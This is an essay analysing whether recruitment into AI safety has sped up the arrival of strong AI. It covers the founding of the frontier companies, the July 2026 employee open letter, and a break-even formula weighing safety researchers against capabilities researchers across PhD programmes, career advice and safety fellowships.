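Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was an early member of LessWrong and had given talks warning about the risk from strong AI. In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 writes that by 2018 another founder, Demis Hassabis, held almost all the executive power, and Legg had started two teams, one to work on safety and one to try to build strong AI. The second team worked in some secrecy, and colleagues nicknamed it the "danger team". It trained AIs to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds, hoping to repeat the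 way evolution produced intelligence, but the researcher doubts that its largest project led anywhere.

DeepMind began working seriously on large language models only after Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, arrived in October 2019. Irving circulated a memo arguing for bigger models and in 2020 helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy.

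At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed hardest to scale up language models. He was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field, and told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that the team wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. According to Hao's book, as quoted in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that its lead would leave time for safety work. He wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once for GPT-3, when other researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but OpenAI's leaders backed Amodei. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta began asking for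 the resources to build something similar.

Amodei and several colleagues left soon afterwards, following a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives, and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art because people need such models to study their dangers. He added that it should not race ahead, build bigger models than other companies or stir up excitement about its models. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion by February 2026, and in October METR estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 plan, although a company that wants to stay close to the state of the art has to speed up whenever its rivals do.

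### Whether the foundings make recruitment net harmful

One reader told Asya Bergal that field-building has probably done strong net harm if these three foundings count as its results. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the same reader allowed that perhaps they shouldn't count. DeepMind is the most doubtful case, since it is older than both 80,000 Hours and MATS. Its founding shows what can happen when ideas about dangerous AI reach ambitious people, but it doesn't show what a fellowship does.

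Bergal answered that the movement must then also get credit for making people aware of the danger. Oliver Habryka agreed, and listed among the benefits a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and a community that people now turn to when they wonder what to do about AI. He thinks these benefits could outweigh the acceleration but, unlike Bergal, finds it "pretty plausible" that the harm has been greater.

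How much safety-minded founders and employees sped up strong AI depends partly on how soon others would have made the same advances. Bergal believes that strong AI would not be much further away without the movement. Hao's reporting suggests otherwise. In the 29 months between the opening of GPT-3 and the release of ChatGPT, rival companies could see that scaling worked, but their executives still hesitated. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders also turned their researchers down. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion without explaining clearly what the technology would be good for. *Moderate accelerationists* guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

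That post is openly one-sided, and the same history contains evidence against it. Researchers who wanted to scale up already worked at Google and Meta. At OpenAI, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever had begun the GPT models, and Altman wanted the biggest possible model for his own reasons. OpenAI might well have scaled up without Amodei, only later. Releasing a chatbot two years early also doesn't bring strong AI forward by two years, because chips would have kept improving anyway and late starters could have made up some of the lost time. This is partly why Christiano could guess that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed strong AI by only one to four weeks.

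*What just happened?* argues that when people at one company could say somebody else would soon have done the same thing, the somebody else was usually another researcher who worried about AI. Suppose three companies could each have released a successful chatbot within three months of one another, all three depended on such people, and everyone else needed two more years. One company holding back alone would have delayed the first chatbot by at most three months, but all three holding back together would have delayed it by two years. The smaller figure is the right one for judging a single decision, such as Irving's move to DeepMind, and the larger is the right one for judging the movement as a whole.

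McAleese estimates that a year of preparation removes 1 percentage point of risk. If the movement brought strong AI forward by one year, it would need to have lowered the risk by at least 1 point in other ways to avoid doing net harm. In Soares's example, a year of preparation could remove 3 points, so the movement would need to have lowered the risk by at least 3.

It is at least as hard to estimate how much of the benefit would have happened anyway as how much of the harm. In 2023, TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is hard to imagine three ordinary software executives signing it, and campaigners have relied on such admissions ever since. But Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most famous researchers, also signed, and some eminent scientists might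 have raised the alarm even without an AI safety movement. Anyone who discounts the harm because another company might have built a chatbot anyway has to discount this benefit for the same reason.

Bergal admits that recruitment can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to the public, putting off potentially sympathetic people, or giving power to people who make things worse. The appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruist donor who went to prison for fraud. Bergal still thinks the overall effect is very positive, and advises sceptics to assess particular programmes instead of rejecting them all. Bergal's team gave more than $150 million for this kind of work in 2025, so Bergal is also judging the team's own grants.

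Habryka would divide the programmes more sharply, into some that are predictably extremely good and others that are predictably extremely bad. He suggested telling them apart by where they send people. In his view, the bad ones mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, while the good ones put people in positions that mainly reward helping others understand what is going on, with some check on whether their beliefs are accurate. He said he would happily register predictions for whole classes of programme, though not for each one. This would be a useful test if people could agree on how to score the predictions.

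Not everyone shares Bergal's expectation that future recruits will speed AI up much less than past ones did. A critic in another discussion argued that most of the acceleration comes from researchers who think for themselves about where AI is going and work out what should come next, rather than from those who follow prestige. On this account, Anthropic caught up from far behind because its staff took self-improving AI seriously while rivals still found the idea odd. That advantage must be smaller now that every frontier company is trying to automate its research, but a recruit who sees the next such idea early could still speed AI up a great deal.

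### Mechanize

In 2025 three people left Epoch AI, a research institute that studies and forecasts AI progress, and founded Mechanize. Their company sells training data meant to help AI do people's jobs, beginning with software engineering. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given Epoch about $9 million as part of its work on AI risk.

Chris Leong, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this a "massive burning of the commons". Forecasters need colleagues who are less worried about AI, because a group that agrees on everything will share the same biases, and they need outsiders to share information with them freely. Leong argued that neither is possible if the less worried colleagues use what they learn to profit from speeding AI up, and that funders would now have less reason to support Epoch. Another forum user pointed out that optimists can easily find ways to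 make money that depend on their staying optimistic.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, replied that AI is unlikely to start improving its own software explosively, so the value of automating software engineering is mostly what employers pay for that work. He added that even if he were wrong about this, he would still consider the work good, because faster AI helps people alive today. Leong objected that someone who fears slow progress could wait to see whether AI stalls before trying to speed it up.

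Another commenter doubted that Epoch could have prevented any of this, because if it hired only people who expect strong AI soon and think it very dangerous, its forecasts would repeat those beliefs. The suggested compromise was to look for people who expect strong AI late, or aren't sure when it will come, but who think even a small risk of extinction is very bad. Under that rule, Epoch might have turned away at least one of Mechanize's founders and lost a forecaster who disagreed with the others.

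Unlike the founders of the three frontier companies, Mechanize's founders never claimed to be building AI in order to make it safe. The case also fits Habryka's test poorly, because Epoch employed people to describe AI progress accurately, which is the kind of position he recommends. He did allow for exceptions within each class, though, and three people account for a small part of a research institute's output. If the three had become average frontier researchers, together they would have brought strong AI forward by about five hours. Their company could have a larger effect because it sells to several frontier developers, though those developers can also buy training data elsewhere.

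### The letter of July 2026

The opposite claim is that people who worry about AI change the companies they join. The largest public sign of that worry is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies. The signers asked the US government to help build tools to pace AI research, and wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

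thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a count of names by company, made on the evening of the letter's release. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers include people in sales and administration, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Senior people signed more readily than the average employee. Anthropic's share could be the largest because its employees worry more, or because its chief executive's signature made it safe for everyone else to sign.

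OpenAI employees risked very little by signing too. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. The signatories wanted different things. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause. But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the world must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Nate Soares thought the wording was far too soft for a technology that experts think might destroy civilisation. thezvi replied that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories.

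If Anthropic's 546 signatories were all average frontier researchers, each bringing strong AI forward by 1.3 hours (the estimate for today's faster pace), together they would bring it forward by about a month. If coordinated pacing would delay strong AI by a year, the letter would make up for that month by raising the chance of such pacing by about 8 percentage points. Many of the signatories don't work on capabilities, so a smaller rise would probably be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more hopeful after the letter came out, but as thezvi notes, part of the reason was presumably that it revealed support that already existed.

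The response from government was mixed. The letter signed in July asked the US government for help, and by 4 August it had more than 1,300 signatures and the support of at least one congressman, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. On 12 September Amodei published the essay calling for slower development, and The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed some version of the idea. President Trump refused to help and called the fears a hoax. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports that two days after the essay he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

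### What the companies did

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes him as saying that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it. The signatories had already answered that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful ones. Still, whether the companies slow down voluntarily is a fair test of how much their conduct has changed.

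According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, had forced OpenAI to stop training its own models for a time. Nolan reports that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. An accident, rather than pressure from employees, caused these changes, and OpenAI had disclosed it a week before the letter appeared. In September Altman said that OpenAI was carrying out safety evaluations before major reinforcement-learning runs, but that pacing does not mean stopping and progress would remain rapid.

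Amodei's essay led Anthropic to make a commitment on outside evaluators, as described in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). METR's study of the company that autumn shows the value and limits of giving outside evaluators access, since the public learned how fast Anthropic was moving but could see little of the evidence. The study is also the best evidence on pace, and it shows that three months after Anthropic's chief executive and hundreds of its staff signed the letter, the company was moving faster than it had in 2025.

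Resignations over safety have had mixed results. The most consequential were the departures from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, which led to the founding of Anthropic, another frontier company. Sutskever later moved to OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, then left to found Safe Superintelligence. People who leave a frontier company over safety are often the people most able to start a new one, so their protest can add a competitor. Timnit Gebru, who worked on the harms of AI at Google, lost her job there over a paper warning about ever larger language models, and Google went on to build such models.

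Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, a few days before Amodei's essay. Newstream's *Tech boys narazili u Trumpa* says that the resignation sharpened the debate, and the order of events makes some influence plausible. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and he cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors as his reasons. Coxon probably affected the essay's timing at most.

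For years most employees said little in public. *What just happened?* reports finding no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. Its author also admits voting down a post critical of the AI companies, apparently for fear of alienating OpenAI. This fits Elmore's complaint that people who work at the companies or hope to join them hold back criticism. Employees have since become more outspoken. In 2026 nearly a thousand at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were then said to be negotiating for a contract on terms that Anthropic had rejected.

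Anthropic's leaders refused to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. The refusal is better evidence of changed conduct than any petition, because it harmed the company. But it concerns how people use AI and has little to do with how soon strong AI arrives.

Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, did affect the pace, but the restraint lasted only until OpenAI had released ChatGPT. *What just happened?*, which is generally hostile to the company, gives it credit for this. If Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is about right for the release of ChatGPT, holding Claude back gained perhaps a few days and at most a few weeks. Even one week would offset the speedup from about 100 average frontier researchers.

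## Comparing degree programmes, career advice and safety fellowships

People who run recruitment programmes can't tell which of their graduates might found the next frontier company, but they can estimate how many ordinary researchers they add to capabilities and to safety. They can then work out whether the safety researchers offset the effect of the capabilities researchers.

### The break-even formula

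Suppose a programme adds *C* capabilities researchers and *S* safety researchers. Each capabilities researcher brings strong AI forward by *a* years, and each year of acceleration adds *r* to the risk of an existential catastrophe, so together they add *C* × *a* × *r*. If each safety researcher takes *b* off the risk, the safety researchers remove *S* × *b*. The two amounts are equal when

*S* / *C* = (*a* × *r*) / *b*

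which is the break-even ratio.

For illustration, take McAleese's guess that a year of acceleration adds 1 percentage point of risk, and suppose that doubling the safety field would remove 1 point as well. With the 1,100 people counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, each safety researcher removes 1/1,100 of a point. Nobody has measured this, and it is the weakest of the inputs. The arrival formula gave *a* as 0.00001 years (about 5 minutes) for an average researcher in a field of 100,000, and 0.0002 years (1.75 hours) for one of 5,000 frontier researchers. The ratios are

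0.00001 × 1 × 1,100 = 0.011

0.0002 × 1 × 1,100 = 0.22

So one safety researcher makes up for about 90 average capabilities researchers, or about 4.5 at frontier companies. If all of a programme's graduates stay in AI, it breaks even when about 1% of them work in safety and the rest are average capabilities researchers, or when 18% work in safety and the rest join frontier companies. The figure of 4.5 is just below the range Kidd gave for MATS, which was 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers per safety researcher.

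Other assumptions change the frontier figure a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Safety researchers needed per frontier capabilities researcher |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| The researcher's lead levels off at 55 minutes | 0.12 |
| A year of acceleration adds 3 points of risk | 0.66 |
| Doubling the safety field removes only 0.1 points | 2.2 |
| A year adds 3 points and doubling removes 0.1 | 6.6 |
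| The capabilities researcher is a top one (17 hours) | 2.1 |
| The capabilities researcher is a founder (one month) | 92 |
| A year of acceleration lowers the risk by 0.5 points | None |

Varying *r* and *b* separately is slightly misleading, because a year's delay is useful partly for the safety research that people do in it. Suppose that is its only use, and that extra people speed up safety research with the same diminishing returns, *λ*, as capabilities research. Over *T* years, one more safety researcher then adds *λ* × *T* / *N*<sub>safe</sub> years' worth of safety work, and each year's worth lowers the risk by *r*. One more capabilities researcher brings strong AI forward by *s* × *λ* × *T* / *N*<sub>cap</sub> years, where *s* is the share of AI progress that comes from better methods. In the ratio between them, *r*, *λ* and *T* all cancel, which leaves

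*s* × *N*<sub>safe</sub> / *N*<sub>cap</sub>

or 0.5 × 1,100 / 5,000 = 0.11. Two people could disagree completely about how dangerous strong AI is, or when it will come, and still agree that one safety researcher makes up for nine at frontier companies.

They would still have to agree on how much of a delay's benefit could come from adding safety researchers instead. Soares thinks some steps in alignment research have to happen in order, and governments also need time to pass laws. If extra people could provide only a tenth of the benefit, the ratio would be 1.1, and a programme that fed frontier companies would need slightly more than half of its graduates in safety. The disagreement about serial research therefore matters more for recruitment than the one about the size of the danger.

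Safety researchers also speed up AI a little. By Christiano's figures, each speeds it up at most a third as much as a capabilities researcher does, which raises the number of safety researchers needed to offset one capabilities researcher only from 0.22 to 0.24. But if doubling the safety field removed only 0.07 points of risk, the speed-up would cancel the whole benefit of adding safety researchers, and no number of them could offset one capabilities researcher.

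If acceleration lowers the risk, *r* is negative and there is no added risk to offset. With *r* at −0.5 points a year, a frontier capabilities researcher lowers the risk by 0.0001 points, while a safety researcher still lowers it by 0.0009, nine times as much. Even someone who welcomes faster AI would therefore have reason to prefer programmes that produce safety researchers, unless they think safety research achieves very little.

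### Publicly funded degrees

In February 2019 the British government named 16 new centres for doctoral training in AI, to support 1,000 students over five years. Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019) describes the aim as keeping the country a world leader in the field. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds research, put in £100 million. Companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft added £78 million and the universities £23 million, so each place cost about £200,000.

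UKRI later awarded another £117 million to 12 centres at 16 universities, to make sure the country has the skills for the "AI era". Students there can specialise in healthcare, agriculture or environmental sustainability as well as in trustworthy AI. In its funding call, UKRI planned five intakes of four-year doctorates starting in 2024–25, so the first students should finish in 2028 and the last in 2032. In March 2024 the UK government announced a much larger scheme, with over £1 billion from public and private sources for more than 4,000 doctoral students in 65 centres, though these centres cover engineering and the physical sciences in general.

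The latest plan is more openly about building AI. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world*, UKRI will spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030. It will also expand doctoral and fellowship routes designed with businesses, and hopes to attract frontier companies to Britain.

Safety is a small part of this training. UKRI (2023) lists a proposed centre called SAINTS, which would train doctoral students to make autonomous systems trustworthy and to set standards for them. If all 12 centres were the same size, it would have about 8% of the places. Its students would learn useful methods for assessing the safety of complex machines, but controlling a superintelligence is a very different problem from making a delivery robot safe.

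Public funders don't set a quota for safety research in an ordinary machine learning degree, so the share of published research on safety is a reasonable guess at the share of graduates who will work on it. The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019 from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. *Whose Safety?*, which covers ten conferences, gives 6.4% for 2025.

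ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds that only about 2% of AI research is about safety, even under a very broad definition. It counts AI research of every kind, and its data stop in 2023, before much of the growth at the big conferences. Many British doctoral students will apply AI to medicine or farming, so 2% may be more accurate for them.

All these shares lie between the two break-even points of 1% and 18%, so the result depends on how many of the other graduates join frontier companies. If only researchers at those companies affect when strong AI arrives, and 8.3% of graduates go into safety, the programme does net harm only when more than 41% of the others join frontier companies. If 2% go into safety, that threshold falls to 9%. Most holders of AI doctorates have probably gone elsewhere, but 9% seems possible in a country where Google DeepMind recruits, especially if the government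 succeeds in attracting other frontier companies.

Safety papers also differ in how much they help. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, 657 are about interpretability, 457 are about training models to behave as intended, and only nine are about controlling AIs that may be misaligned. Much of the research on control appears in blog posts and reports instead, but someone who thinks control matters most would put the useful share far below 8.3%.

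Ordinary universities seem to produce most of the safety papers. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the researchers could retrieve, only 150 had a visible link to a safety organisation or funder. Their search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. A critic could reply that the other 804 papers are the least concerned with existential risk. If only the 150 count, the safety share falls to about 1.3%, and a programme does net harm once more than 6% of its other graduates join frontier companies.

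It is also uncertain who would have entered the field anyway. Where departments turn away good applicants, a new publicly funded place usually adds a researcher, while a career adviser's encouragement is less likely to. But some of the students who take these places would otherwise have gone straight into industry. If strong AI is five years away, a student who spends four of those years working on crop diseases instead of at a frontier company delays it by about 1.4 hours. The scheme that UKRI (2026) announced in October funds 20 Turing AI Fellows and supports work on personalised medicine, clean energy and nuclear safety, which probably speeds up strong AI very little.

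The conclusion about public degrees is therefore weak. They probably do slight harm if acceleration is dangerous and only narrow safety work is useful, and slight good if most conference papers on safety are useful. Either way, the effect is small for students who start now, because many of them will graduate after 2030. Funders could make the benefit clearer by reserving more places for safety, since moving one student from a future frontier capabilities job to safety does about as much good as adding 1.2 safety researchers.

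### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours recommended internships at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI in 2017, partly because they could lead to job offers, but did not mention that the interns might speed up AI. By June 2023 it was discussing this risk. In the first version of its review of jobs at leading AI companies, it concluded that advancing AI capabilities in general was "probably harmful". But it thought that many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm, and guessed that it was right to recommend some that might be harmful.

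80,000 Hours rewrote *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) in August 2024 and made its advice stricter. It now advises readers to avoid most jobs at these companies unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good. This covers sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources as well as engineering, because anything that makes the company more successful probably speeds up AI. Arden Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned. These included Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after its board fired him, and the departure of senior safety staff who reportedly never got the computing power OpenAI had promised them.

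80,000 Hours still highly recommends some jobs at frontier companies, including technical safety research, some policy work, writing the rules under which a company releases its models, and protecting the models from theft. People in these jobs can reduce the risk even if their employer increases it, and they often have better models and more computing power than they would have outside. 80,000 Hours thinks that, among kinds of capabilities work, scaling up the largest models speeds up strong AI the most. Fine-tuning and building applications speed it up less, in its view, though good products bring in money for the next model.

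The job board follows the same rule. 80,000 Hours lists 39 openings at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security. But a reader who applies for one of these jobs may end up in another. The career review mentions companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other roles during hiring.

80,000 Hours also rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. It argues that companies hire the applicant they think is best, who will probably do more than the runner-up. It adds that high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent, and that replacement is hard to model. This reasoning is more convincing for exceptional researchers than for beginners.

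Critics want a stricter rule. A reader of the 2023 review compared its question to asking whether to take a job at an oil company outside renewables. The reply was that burning oil is clearly harmful, whereas a careful AI company could greatly reduce existential risk. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, that one more researcher won't change that, and that an employee who does discover something important may be legally unable to share it outside the company. If these claims are right, *b* is close to zero even for the safety jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends.

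Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, still said "it's complicated" in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He warned that it is suspiciously convenient to conclude that a highly paid job at a famous company is the best way to help the world. He wants people who take such a job to have a concrete strategy, and friends who will tell them when their standards slip. Todd thinks much of the disagreement comes from how likely people think a catastrophe is, and in particular from whether they think alignment research has any hope. The formula suggests that the prospects of alignment research matter more. If safety work can reduce the danger, a greater danger raises both *r* and *b*, but if alignment research is hopeless, only *r* is left.

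The best argument for a capabilities job is that it can prepare someone for safety work. Based on 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS Research reports that frontier companies mostly fill jobs putting safety methods into real products with their own engineers. Outsiders have trouble learning the skills needed for these jobs. In Todd's example, a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the time spent within about five years.

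Suppose a person has five years and can either do safety work throughout or spend the first year in a frontier capabilities job. On the illustrative numbers, the detour is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 31% more productive in the remaining four years. Most of that gain is needed to make up for the lost year, since even a harmless year of training would have to raise productivity by 25%. With the pessimistic ratio of 6.6 from the table, the person would have to become 2.9 times as productive, which is a lot to expect from one year. Even on the milder numbers, a two-year detour requires an 81% gain. The person also has to return to safety work, and friends, salary and shares in the company all make that harder.

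Career advice adds fewer people to AI than the size of its audience might suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that 88% of the board's users since 2025 had clicked mostly or only on AI jobs. Most were presumably interested in AI before they saw the board, so the advice can mainly change which AI job they take. In July 2026 the board stopped listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, which will push a few more people into AI. Unlike the doctoral students of 2017, these people are experienced and can start at once, and the board sends them to jobs on AI risk.

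Many of those jobs aren't in research. In an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), Todd says organisations working on AI risk are often short of managers, accountants, recruiters and people who can explain the issue to the public. A good office manager at a safety organisation hardly speeds up AI, and can free several researchers to do more. The formula counts only researchers, so it understates how well this advice does.

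The assessment of today's career advice is moderately favourable. It is also firmer than the assessment of the 2017 advice, which sent readers to frontier companies without warning them about the pace of AI. The main remaining uncertainty is whether safety jobs at those companies do good. There is also no public count of how many readers took or avoided a capabilities job because of the advice.

### Safety fellowships

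MATS has tried hardest to choose people who want to reduce the risk. It advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety forums and chat groups, and on the 80,000 Hours job board. It tested applicants' knowledge of AI safety and, a month into the fellowship, required each fellow to write a plan explaining what danger their research was meant to address and how the research would help.

The low pay was a weaker filter than it looks. According to *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, the grants were smaller than industry pay but substantially higher than comparable academic salaries, so a typical fellow from a university could get a pay rise by joining. The stipend therefore discourages people who already have industry offers more than it discourages ambitious students hoping for one.

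The fellowship's alumni data suggest about eight people in safety for each one in capabilities, about 36 times the illustrative break-even ratio of 0.22. Even if nine out of ten of the safety researchers would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship would add 0.8 safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, which would still be enough. It would not be enough if doubling the safety field removed only 0.1 points of risk, or if the few who went into capabilities were all top researchers.

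A shortage of senior researchers could also reverse the result. MATS Research found that safety organisations often have money to hire but nobody to supervise newcomers, so they take only people who need little help. If this fixes the number of safety jobs, a fellow who gets one keeps somebody else out. Suppose 100 fellows would otherwise have stayed out of AI, and 80 go into safety and 10 into frontier capabilities jobs. If 72 of the 80 displace another candidate, and half of the displaced candidates become capabilities researchers at frontier companies, the fellowship adds 8 safety researchers and 46 capabilities researchers. Offsetting 46 capabilities researchers takes about 10 safety researchers, so the fellowship does slight net harm. If only a quarter of the displaced candidates went into capabilities, it would do slight net good.

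These assumptions are pessimistic. Kidd thinks most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, and some alumni start organisations that hire others. Three had founded new teams or organisations by 2023. MATS also led 48 of the safety papers in the three-conference count, more than any other organisation, which is hard to explain if it only moves people between existing jobs. The case for fellowships is the strongest of the three kinds of recruitment, as long as places to work keep growing with the number of fellows.

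Fellows may find it harder to get safety jobs. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI does more of it, and more people who can choose research directions or supervise others. A fellow with those abilities could create jobs for several other fellows. But frontier companies are also short of people with those abilities, and making up for a fellow who has them and leaves for capabilities takes about ten times as much safety work as making up for an average frontier researcher.
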